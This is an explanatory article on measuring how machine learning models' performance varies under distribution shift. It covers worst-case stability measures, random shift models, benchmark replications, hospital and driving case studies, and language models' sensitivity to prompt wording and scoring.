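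For the invented hospital, this gives an error rate of about 6.32 + 1.47δ + 1.15δ² per cent. The slope is the average covariance between the test order and the loss among patients of the same kind. It is positive here because the extra errors on tested healthy patients outweigh the errors that testing avoids among the ill. Both the slope and the curvature come from the original data without reweighting. When δ has many components, fast algorithms can find the highest point of the approximation within a given distance of zero. The approximation can fail for large shifts, as in the last row of the table.

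Their main experiment used a classifier that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. They trained an image generator on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to create pictures with any mix of nine attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick. This let them measure the classifier's actual accuracy after each shift. The shifts had 31 parameters and a maximum length of 2, and the researchers repeated the search on 100 samples.

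| Average over 100 searches | Second-order approximation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss of accuracy | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Loss of accuracy the method predicted | about 5 points | about 9 points |
| Computing time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

In 96% of the searches, the approximation found a more harmful shift than reweighting did. When both methods estimated accuracy under the shift the approximation had found, their errors were almost identical. Reweighting's main weakness was therefore in the search, where it settled on shifts whose harm it greatly overestimated.

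In one typical result, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. This shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size, which suggests that the classifier relied on those attributes. When the maximum shift length was 8 instead of 2, accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points.

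The comparison is clean because the faces were generated, but this also meant the analyst knew every attribute and how it arose. The method requires data on the variables that shift, so it can model a larger share of bald women in the photographs but not a new camera that changes how every photograph looks. Thams and colleagues warn that the result can give false confidence if the chosen shifts leave out important real ones.

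### A price for moving a case and a price for reweighting it

Both methods change only how often existing kinds of case occur, so they cannot represent a faulty sensor or a typing error, which can give a case values that have never occurred before. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows both kinds of change by using optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by the least change needed to turn one into the other.

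The analyst sets a price θ₁ for moving a case to new input values and a price θ₂ for changing its weight. If a case starts with weight 1 and ends with weight w, its cost is

θ₁ × w × (distance moved)² + θ₂ × (w log w − w + 1)

The weights must still average 1, and the correct answers can't change. Stability is the lowest average cost of a change that raises the model's weighted average loss to the limit. If θ₁ is infinite, only the weights can change, and the measure reduces to the one based on KL divergence. If θ₂ is infinite, only the input values can change.

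For example, suppose a model errs on 10 of 100 loan applicants, and another 10 have inputs 0.1 units from values that would make it err. The rest are far from such values. The limit is an error rate of 20%, and moving and reweighting each have a penalty factor of 1. Reaching the limit by reweighting alone gives a penalty of 0.044, the same as the KL measure. Moving the 10 nearby applicants gives a penalty of 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. If those applicants were 1 unit away, moving them would give a penalty of 0.1, and reweighting would have the smaller penalty. Unlike the ungrouped KL measure, this measure can therefore distinguish two models with the same error rate.

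To find the combination with the lowest total penalty, a computer searches for the best new position for each case. It gives more weight to cases where the move raises the loss by more than the penalty for moving, and adjusts one further number until the average loss reaches the limit. For neural networks, the search for new positions is only approximate, so it can miss a harmful move with a small penalty and make the model look more stable than it is.

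The distance also depends on the units. Recording income in cents instead of dollars multiplies its contribution to every squared distance by 10,000, so an analyst has to put the inputs on comparable scales before the distances are meaningful.

### Three ways of training compared

Blanchet and colleagues used the measure to compare three ways of training a small neural network. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the loss after moving each training case a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, and tilted training gives extra weight to cases with a high loss. The networks used census data to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000, with 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. The limit was an average cross-entropy loss of 3, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about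 5%.

Both special methods produced much more stable networks than ordinary training did. Adversarial training did best when the test put a low penalty on moving cases, and tilted training did best when it put a low penalty on reweighting them. The researchers found a similar pattern when predicting who had public health insurance and which COVID-19 patients in Brazil would die.

This comparison is partly circular. Adversarial training prepares a model for the same kind of movement that θ₁ penalizes, and tilted training uses the same exponential weighting that θ₂ produces. The result shows that the measure can detect the protection each method is designed to give. It doesn't show that a high score predicts good performance on real data from another state or a later year. Namkoong and colleagues made that check with later health surveys.

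Training that protects a model against one kind of change may not protect it against another, so developers need to know which kind to expect before they choose a training method.

### Stability of a single feature

The same measure can test one input at a time if the analyst lets that input change and holds all others fixed. A low score means that a small change in this input can degrade the model's performance to the allowed limit.

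Blanchet and colleagues scored how sensitive two income models, a neural network and a logistic regression, were to each feature, with the limit set at a 40% error rate. The models had similar accuracy (82% and 83%), but the logistic regression was less sensitive to its inputs. Both were notably sensitive to the feature that records whether a person is American Indian.

This led the researchers to compare accuracy across racial groups. The neural network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the worst-served group. They then retrained it adversarially, moving only the American Indian feature. This raised accuracy for the worst-served group markedly, and by more than moving all the racial features did.

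The score was a useful clue, but it doesn't measure the accuracy gap. A model with no data on race would have no sensitivity to it, but could still make more errors for one group. Comparing accuracy by race would have found the gap directly. The size of the gap may also be uncertain. If a group made up 1% of the 5,000 people the researchers used to compare training methods, it would have only 50 members, and an accuracy of 72% would have a standard error of about 6 points.

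The feature scores were more informative in the COVID-19 study, which covered 6,882 patients from early 2020. Both models were very sensitive to age. The logistic regression was highly accurate for people under 40 and people aged 70 or over, but its macro F1, which gives deaths and survivals equal importance, was much lower. It tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old, whatever their symptoms. Training a separate model for each age group substantially improved macro F1 for both young and old.

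On the insurance task, unlike the income task, the neural network was less sensitive to its inputs than the simpler model. It was also more accurate, at 71% against 67%, so choosing the simpler model doesn't guarantee stability.

### Fairness as stability

A change in the shares of demographic groups is particularly easy to specify. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) use this kind of shift to define fairness in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. They track how often a model gives a positive answer, such as approving a loan, instead of how often it is wrong.

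In their example, a model gives a positive answer to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. If group 1 makes up a share π of the population, the overall rate of positive answers is

0.8 × (1 − π) + 0.4 × π = 0.8 − 0.4π

As π rises from 0 to 1, the rate falls from 80% to 40%, so the largest possible change is 40 percentage points, which equals the gap between the groups. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires this gap to be zero, so a model satisfies it exactly when its overall rate of positive answers doesn't depend on the mix of groups.

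Other definitions of fairness correspond to other shifts. Equal opportunity requires that people who deserve a positive answer be equally likely to get one in every group. This is equivalent to stability when the proportions of the groups change only among those people. Individual fairness, which requires similar answers for similar people, is equivalent to stability when each person's inputs change slightly.

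Taturyan and colleagues also developed a training method that keeps the rate of positive answers close to a chosen target for a wide range of group shares. It combines models trained on different group mixes. In tests on two standard datasets, one on income and one on criminal reoffending, the method kept the rate much closer to the target than other methods did. Its accuracy was often competitive, but on the income data under demographic parity, it lost more accuracy than other methods when the fairness requirement was strict. The researchers also trained models on California census data and tested them on 11 other states. The rate stayed closer to the target than with other methods, but it still varied because the states differ in more than their racial mix.

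The rate of positive answers can stay constant whether or not the answers are right. A bank that approves every applicant gives stable answers, like the program that answers "no pneumonia" to every X-ray. The bank also satisfies demographic parity, but its error rate still changes with the share of applicants who default.

### When a single prediction flips

These methods all average over a population, but a doctor may want to know how far to trust the answer for one patient. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) measure how much a classifier's learned distribution could change before its answer for a given case changes. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, learns how common each class is and how common each feature value is within each class, then picks the class that makes the observed case most probable.

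This measure differs from the classifier's confidence. Suppose two diseases are equally common and a patient has one symptom. If the learned probability of the symptom is 40% for disease A and 20% for disease B, the classifier gives A a probability of two thirds. It does the same if the probabilities are 2% and 1%. In the first case, B would be equally likely if both learned probabilities were wrong by 10 percentage points in opposite directions. In the second, errors of half a point would be enough. The full method also allows for errors in how common the diseases are and works with three ways of measuring the change, including total variation distance.

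Detavernier and De Bock tested their measures on 11 datasets. They ranked each classifier's predictions by robustness, discarded the least robust and calculated accuracy on the rest. For naive Bayes, using one of the three measures, average accuracy was 82.2% after discarding 10% of predictions and 93.1% after discarding 90%. For generative forests, which are random forests that also model how likely each input is, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 90.5% with the measure based on total variation.

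For the forests, three measures of uncertainty that don't require retraining did much worse, reaching about 81% accuracy after discarding 90% of predictions. A measure that requires retraining the classifier on many resamples reached 91.7%. Detavernier and De Bock call these experiments preliminary and decline to name a best measure, because the order depends on the model and on how many predictions are discarded. The experiments didn't introduce any distribution shift. Detavernier and De Bock leave testing the new measures under shift to future work, though they report that their earlier work found this approach particularly well suited to shift.

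### How much the answer depends on the analyst

A common objection to all these tests is that the result depends on which shifts the analyst allows. In the invented hospital, an analyst who considers only cuts in testing, with δ between −1 and 0, finds a worst error rate of 6.3%, the same as the test score. With the same model and data, an analyst who also considers increases up to δ = 2 finds 14.3%.

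Choosing the wrong kind of shift can be worse than assuming that nothing has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a model that predicts whether customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Customers' recorded activity can fall because they are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a fault in the company's data system has replaced some figures with zeros. The researchers simulated both cases, then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, with one method that reweights customers and another that uses optimal transport to move their recorded values. Here optimal transport reproduces an observed shift instead of searching for the worst one.

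| What changed | Error if the analyst assumes no change | Error with reweighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded values only | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when the change it assumes occurred, and did worse than the no-change estimate otherwise. An analyst setting θ₁ and θ₂ for a worst-case test must similarly choose between changes in the population and changes in the records.

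Defenders of these tests can reply that every evaluation, even an ordinary test score, depends on an assumption about shift, and that a restricted test at least makes the assumption visible. The unrestricted KL measure treats two shifts with the same KL divergence as equally large, even if one is routine and the other impossible. If a developer writes down that testing may increase but the patients will stay the same, a doctor can check that assumption without understanding the mathematics.

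Making the assumption visible is a good reply to the claim that restricted tests are arbitrary, but the assumption can still be wrong, and a developer who wants a good result can choose a narrow set of shifts. To guard against this, someone else can choose the set, or the developer can commit to it before calculating any results. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that an outside reviewer, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, could use their method.

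The choice can also leave out a variable that nobody recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates the worst performance that unrecorded variables could cause, given the analyst's limits on the strength of their influence. Those limits are also assumptions, but an analyst who has some correct answers from the new setting can adjust them until the calculated worst case matches the model's actual performance there.

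Past differences between real settings give a firmer basis for choosing how large a shift to allow. Hospital B ordered tests about twice as often as Hospital A. Suppose testing in the invented hospital also doubled, from 17% to 34% of patients, with every patient's log-odds of being tested rising by the same amount. The model's error rate would then rise from 6.3% to about 10%.

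## Measuring volatility across real places and periods

The most direct way to measure volatility is to score one model on labelled data from several real places or periods and see how much the scores vary. Unlike a worst-case test, this needs no assumption about which shifts could occur, but it covers only places and periods that have labelled data. The model has to stay the same throughout, because if developers retrain it between two months, a change in its score may come from the retraining.

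### Average, worst case, spread and share retained

Suppose a lender tries Models S and U in four regions, where group B makes up 5%, 10%, 30% and 40% of applicants. Model S is right 90% of the time in all four. Model U is right 92.5%, 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, respectively.

| | Model S | Model U |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy in the worst region | 90% | 75% |
| Standard deviation between regions | 0 points | 8.3 points |
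| Average share of test accuracy retained | 100% | 94% |

This average counts every region equally, so if most applicants live in the region where group B is rarest, Model U could make fewer errors overall than Model S. For people who live in the worst region, that region's result matters more than the average. Yu and colleagues note that benchmarks with a small minority group usually focus on the worst group's score, while those with more balanced data focus on the average over all test cases.

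The standard deviation and the share retained are misleading without the average, because a model that is equally poor everywhere does well on both. The share retained also depends on how the evaluator measures performance. When Model U's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, it retains 83% of its accuracy, but its error rate becomes two and a half times as high. If guessing would be right half the time, the model's advantage over guessing falls from 40 points to 25, so it retains only 63% of that advantage.

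### Subtracting the sampling noise

Scores vary between months even if the distribution stays the same, because each month's cases are a sample. Suppose a model's monthly accuracy averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each month has 400 cases. Sampling alone would give a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

Independent sources of variation add up as variances, which are squared standard deviations. The standard deviation left for real change is therefore

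√(3² − 1.5²) = √6.75 ≈ 2.6 points

This figure is uncertain. With twelve months of data, and assuming monthly scores are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the real standard deviation runs from about 1.5 to 4.9 points. If the observed standard deviation is below 1.5 points, the estimate is zero, although small real changes may still exist.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If the 400 cases were really 100 patients with four nearly identical readings each, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, and there would be no evidence of real change. Sampling noise also depends on the number of cases at each place. A hospital with 50 cases has a standard error of 4.2 points at 90% accuracy. When places differ in size, an evaluator should calculate the sampling variance for each one and subtract the average from the observed variance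 across places.

Noise affects the worst case even more. A model whose true accuracy stays at 90% will score about 87.6% on average in the worst of twelve months, and about 86.5% in the worst of sixty. A longer record therefore makes a steady model look worse. A small hospital is also more likely than a large one to have the worst score by chance.

The standard deviation ignores the order of the months. A steady fall from 95% to 85% over a year has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and so do the same twelve scores in random order. Only the first pattern suggests that next month will be worse, so the evaluator should also plot the scores by date.

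### Shifts as many small random changes

The noise correction gives the size of the real variation but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is the random shift model in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024), in which many small, unrelated causes each make some kinds of cases slightly more or less common. For example, when two research teams follow the same protocol, small unintended differences can affect every part of their data.

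The construction starts by dividing all possible cases into m regions that are equally common in the original distribution. Each region gets an independent random weight that raises or lowers its share, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. The weights apply to inputs and correct answers together, so the mix of inputs and the relation between input and answer both change. If an evaluator then samples n cases from the new distribution and averages any quantity over them,

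variance of the average ≈ (1/n + δ²) × variance between individual cases

The 1/n term is ordinary sampling noise. The strength of the shift is δ², the variance of the weights (scaled to average 1) divided by m.

For right-or-wrong scoring at 90% accuracy, the variance between cases is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the monthly example, the standard deviation of 3 points is a variance of 0.0009, so 1/400 + δ² = 0.0009/0.09 = 0.01, and δ² is 0.0075. A month of 400 cases therefore estimates the model's long-run accuracy only as precisely as 100 cases from an unchanging distribution would. Collecting 4,000 cases a month would reduce the standard deviation from 3.0 to 2.6 points, and collecting even more would barely reduce it further.

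Smaller groups vary more because fewer random changes cancel out within them. A group that makes up a quarter of all cases and has the same error rate as the whole population would have a real standard deviation of about 5.2 points, twice the population's.

The same δ² applies to every average, including averages of inputs, so an evaluator can estimate it without knowing the correct answers and use it to predict how much accuracy will vary. This depends on the strong assumption, stated in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022), that events with equal probability are perturbed similarly. In *Calibrated inference* (2022), an earlier paper on the same approach, the variance of a shift is likewise proportional to the ordinary variance in the data.

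Under that condition, Models S and U would be equally volatile, because each has a 10% probability of error. Model U is more volatile only if the shares of A and B move more than other features of the data, as they might if a lender starts advertising to a new kind of customer. The random shift model therefore describes background variation between similar settings and leaves out the kind of shift that makes Model U more volatile than Model S.

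### How the random shift model fits real data

*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 28 September 2026) tested the random shift model on daily sales of 50 items in ten stores from 2013 to 2017. It compared many averages between one store and each of the others, and divided each difference by the standard error expected from sampling alone. Without any shift, these standardised differences would be normally distributed with variance 1. They were roughly normal but had a larger variance, as the model implies.

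The excess over 1 gives an estimate of the shift:

δ² ≈ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × (average squared difference − 1)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes and a negative result counts as zero. With 400 cases in each sample and an average squared difference of 2.5, for example, δ² is 0.005 × 1.5 = 0.0075. The estimate is reliable only when it combines many averages.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler use δ² to decide how far to adjust a model for a new place when they have only summaries of the data there, such as average sales per item. A full correction trusts the summaries completely, and the best fraction of it is

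(1/n₁ + δ²) / (1/n₁ + δ² + 1/n₂)

where n₁ now counts the original training cases and n₂ the cases behind the new summaries. With 5,000 training cases and summaries of 300 new ones, the fraction is about 6% if there is no shift. If δ² is 0.0075, it is about 70%.

The researchers also predicted blood lead levels in a US health survey, with training and target years at least ten years apart. The unadjusted model had an average squared error of 0.107. With summaries of 800 people, an adjustment that ignored shift reduced the error to 0.083, and one that allowed for shift reduced it to 0.074. With summaries of ten people, the error was 0.106 for the adjustment that ignored shift and 0.085 for the one that allowed for it.

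The fit was worse here than for the stores. Data from 2001 and 2005 showed little shift in the recorded variables, but the differences between 1999 and 2017 were clearly not normally distributed. Zhang and Rothenhäusler suggest that another kind of shift may have occurred on top of the random one. The adjustment still helped in most comparisons despite the worse fit, so its success here isn't evidence that the random shift model is correct.

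### Typical shifts and worst shifts

A random shift and a worst-case shift of the same size can have very different effects. For example, suppose a model gets about 13 of 133 equally common kinds of case wrong. If each kind is reweighted independently at random, using an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is about 0.42. That is a large shift, but the error rate typically moves by only 2.6 percentage points, because some of the 13 kinds become more common and others less. A worst-case shift with the same KL divergence makes all 13 more common and raises the error rate from 10% to about 46%.

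Jeong and Rothenhäusler argue that worst-case analysis may be too conservative in many real applications. A hospital that wants to know how accurate a model will be in an ordinary month needs the random shift figure of 2.6 points rather than the worst-case figure of 46%. But shifts cancel out only when they have many independent causes. In an epidemic, a single cause makes all cases of the disease more common at once, and a model that misses those cases will do far worse than the random shift model implies.

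### Building ImageNet's test set again

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a dataset can introduce a shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the same instructions for checking labels, and selected 10,000 images.

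Every classifier did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet test set was large enough to keep sampling error within about 1 point, so chance could not explain the drop there.

Another possible cause was that researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old test images over nearly a decade. If so, later classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The opposite happened. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a line:

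new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and the classifiers' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

Whether more accurate classifiers were also more robust depends on the measure. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the most accurate classifier and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, a much older network. The most accurate classifier kept a larger share of its accuracy (87%, compared with 78% for AlexNet), but its error rate rose by a larger proportion (63%, compared with 29%).

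A later study, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), found that much of the drop came from how the researchers had matched the images. They had tried to make the two sets equally clear by matching selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the labelled object. A limited number of workers can only give an estimate of this frequency. An image that seven out of ten workers accept may have a true rate of 60% or 80%. If the new pool contains more unclear images than the old one did, an image with a score of 70% is more likely to be an unclear one that scored too high by chance. The new set was therefore harder than its measured frequencies suggested. After correcting for this, the study estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

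### When old accuracy predicts new accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same linear pattern across more than 3,000 trained models. They included two shifts from WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. In one, models classify satellite images from later years than their training data, and their score is their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. In the other, models identify animals in photographs from cameras at new locations.

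The researchers transformed each accuracy with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. This prevents the trend from bending as accuracy approaches 100%. They then measured R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that a straight line explains. R² was 0.996 between the original and new ImageNet test sets and 0.984 for the satellite images. On the animal photographs, it was 0.88 for models pre-trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models without pre-training, and the two groups followed different lines.

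On CIFAR-10, changing model size, training duration or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. Such a line is more informative than the total variation bound, which does not show which models will do better. If a shift follows a line, developers can test a few models on the new data and estimate how the others would perform.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of images of tissue that may contain breast cancer. Its test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Random seeds did not explain all of this spread, because it remained after the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Adding strong artificial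 variation to the training images reduced the spread substantially.

The trend can even reverse, with models that are more accurate on old data doing worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels and irrelevant features together can be enough to cause this. A model can use irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels in its training data. This may reduce accuracy only slightly on similar data, but it causes errors when those features change. Sanyal and colleagues found that shortcuts can have the same effect.

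Shortcuts also make accuracy harder to predict when the correct answers for the new data are missing. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for making such predictions, existing methods failed on groups with strong shortcuts but did much better on groups without shortcuts. When five of the methods were tested on single categories of image, their average rank correlations between predicted and actual performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.79.

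### Concept shift in tabular data

Most of the evidence for a linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data comes from images, where people can usually tell the correct answer from the input alone. Tables of data about people often leave out things that affect the answer. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 22 methods on five tabular datasets, with more than 86,000 combinations of method and settings, and named the resulting benchmark WhyShift.

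One study examined 169 pairs of old and new settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. It used a method from Cai and colleagues to divide each loss into the part due to a change in the mix of inputs and the part due to a change in the relation between inputs and answers, known as concept shift. Concept shift accounted for more than half the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, though the paper's introduction says it was the main cause in 80%.

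These percentages describe only pairs with a large drop. They also depend on which variables the data includes, as the earlier comparison of West Virginia and Maryland showed with education. The percentages might be different for pairs with smaller drops, or for the same places with more complete records.

The seven examples below compare accuracy in the old and new settings across all the methods. In the last one, the researchers created an artificial shift by changing the age mix within California.

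| Prediction task and shift | Lost accuracy, in points | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
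| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The two cases with little concept shift have the closest fit to a line. A model that learns the relation between inputs and answers better will often do better in both settings if that relation stays the same, but may not do better in the new setting if it changes. The share of concept shift doesn't determine the fit, though, since the taxi data has the largest share and a moderate R², while the accident data has a much smaller share and almost no linear relation.

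*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a linear trend across its tabular tasks, so the pattern can hold for tabular data. To know whether test scores will rank models correctly in a new setting, a developer needs labelled results from that setting or one very like it.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much a new model could improve on the old one:

relative regret = (old model's error rate ÷ lowest achievable error rate) − 1

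where both error rates are for the new setting and the lowest is over models of the same type. If the old model errs on 30% of cases and the best new one on 20%, the relative regret is 50%. For several popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups, it was small. A model trained on the largest group was almost as good for the smallest group as a model trained on that group. An evaluator who used only those benchmarks could conclude that models transfer well, and then be surprised when one moves from California to Puerto Rico.

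The researchers later revised the study, most recently in August 2025, under the title *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. It reports that training methods designed for robustness performed no better than ordinary ones, and that their results varied greatly with the type of shift. For methods that train against a worst-case distribution, the choice of underlying model and settings mattered more than the set of shifts they were designed to withstand.

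### Models in hospitals and over time

Benchmarks use historical data, so they can miss problems that appear when an organisation depends on a model. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, the warning system whose alerts rose sharply at the start of the pandemic. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

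Not all of the difference in AUC counts as volatility, because the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently from Epic, so the two evaluations partly measured different tasks. Data from a single hospital also can't show how much performance varies between hospitals. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one US network and found considerable variation, which is closer to a direct measurement of volatility. Epic had revised the model by then. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that the company had changed how the model defined sepsis onset and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

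Vela and colleagues studied the effect of time more systematically in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), using four standard types of model and 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They trained a model on past data, left it unchanged and tested it at a later date, then repeated this many times with different starting dates. Performance got worse with age in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

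Varying the starting date is an important strength of this design. If every model had started in 2015, the effect of being four years old couldn't be separated from the effect of whatever happened in 2019. But the 91% measures how often performance got worse, not by how much. The datasets also weren't a random sample of real deployments, so the figure isn't the chance that a deployed model will deteriorate. And the design doesn't show whether performance fell because the later cases were harder or because the models were out of date.

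Developers' training procedures can make ageing worse. In their 2025 conference paper *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye found that the way developers split past data between training and validation is a key reason why neural networks for tabular data do badly on later periods. Developers use validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. A comparison over time therefore measures the effect of these choices as well as the shift.

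### Quality and stability in driving

Evaluators can also create controlled shifts from real records by choosing which cases to hold back for testing. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) did this for trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts where vehicles will move next. The researchers divided about 45,000 recorded driving scenes in four ways. One division was random. The others held back the scenes with the most irrelevant road users (which the researchers then removed), those that posed the greatest safety challenge to the vehicle, or those with unusual road layouts.

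Navarro and colleagues trained four transformer models on each division, along with a simple baseline that used only the vehicle's own past movement. They gave each model two scores, quality and stability, and higher is better for both. Quality is the baseline's error divided by the model's error. Stability, as they define it, is the model's error under the random division divided by its error under the shifted one. It compares observed performance and does not search for the smallest harmful shift. Both scores average over five error measures and combine results on familiar and held-back scenes by taking the square root of their product.

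Averaging the published scores over the three shifts gives these results:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The baseline is the most stable model, because it had little performance to lose, but its quality is by far the worst. The stability and quality rankings are almost opposite, although a model could in principle lead both. A developer who chose by stability alone would pick the baseline, whose predicted end points on the held-back scenes were typically 8 to 13 metres from the true ones, compared with 2 to 6 metres for the other models.

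AutoBot shows the same problem with a safety measure. On the held-back scenes that were most challenging for safety, the share of its predictions that passed too close to another road user rose by 45%, compared with 27% for Wayformer. But AutoBot's rate was still lower, at 3.2% against 6.6%.

The stability score can also hide a drop in accuracy. On those same scenes, Wayformer's final position error was 11% higher than on familiar ones, but its stability was 1.03, which suggests a slight improvement. Removing the hardest scenes had made the familiar part easier, and the gain there offset the drop on the held-back scenes. An evaluator who wants to know how a model handles difficult traffic should look at the two parts separately.

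Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per division and attributed all the differences to the shifts. But a new random seed can also change how a model performs on shifted data, so a difference as small as that between 0.97 and 0.99 may be due to chance.

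## Language models under changed wording, tasks and users

Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text, and developers usually disclose only part of what it contains, so it is hard to establish that a test question lies outside the training distribution. The question may have appeared in the training data word for word, in translation or with different numbers. GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems, dates from 2021, so newer models may have been trained on its questions and answers.

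A company that uses a language model can still compare its test prompts with the prompts its users send. Test prompts are often short and tidy, while production prompts may contain typos, long documents or earlier conversation. If the model does worse on production prompts, the company has a problem whether or not the training data covered them. Four kinds of test examine different parts of the difference between test and production prompts.

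| What changes | What stays fixed | How evaluators score it | What a drop can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | The problem and its answer | Accuracy across several versions of each question | The answers, or the scoring, depend on wording |
| Numbers or irrelevant details | The method of solution | Accuracy on originals and on variants | Memorised originals, harder arithmetic, distraction or faulty variants |
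| Type of problem | The model, and often the subject | Accuracy on the new type | A skill doesn't carry over, or the new type is harder |
| Users | The model | Ratings of a sample of real conversations | A real loss in use, from any mixture of causes |

### Reworded and reformatted questions

In an early study from 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and separators, and accuracy on a single task moved by up to 76 percentage points (Golsefid, 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*). Another early study, reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), covered 20 models and 39 tasks and found that paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. More capable models already seemed less sensitive. In a comparison described in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), GPT-4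 depended less on format than GPT-3.5 but was still affected by it.

Part of the effect came from the scoring. If a program accepts only the letter B, it marks a model wrong for writing out the text of option B. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They compared rigid scoring with scoring by another language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For Gemma 2 on a set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models much more consistent across templates, raising the average rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

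*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found, in 140,000 answers from four models, that much of the difference in accuracy between formats came from whether a program could read the answer. An unreadable answer is still a failure if the company's own software has to read it, so an evaluator should score answers the way they will be used in production.

*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge model can itself be sensitive to prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose between pairs of answers under two equivalent sets of instructions, with 20 trials per question. One judge's majority choice was the same under both sets for only eight of ten questions, and the other's for only seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and Hua and colleagues found better agreement when they checked their own judge. A different judge model gave almost the same average scores,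 and human verdicts closely matched the judge's.

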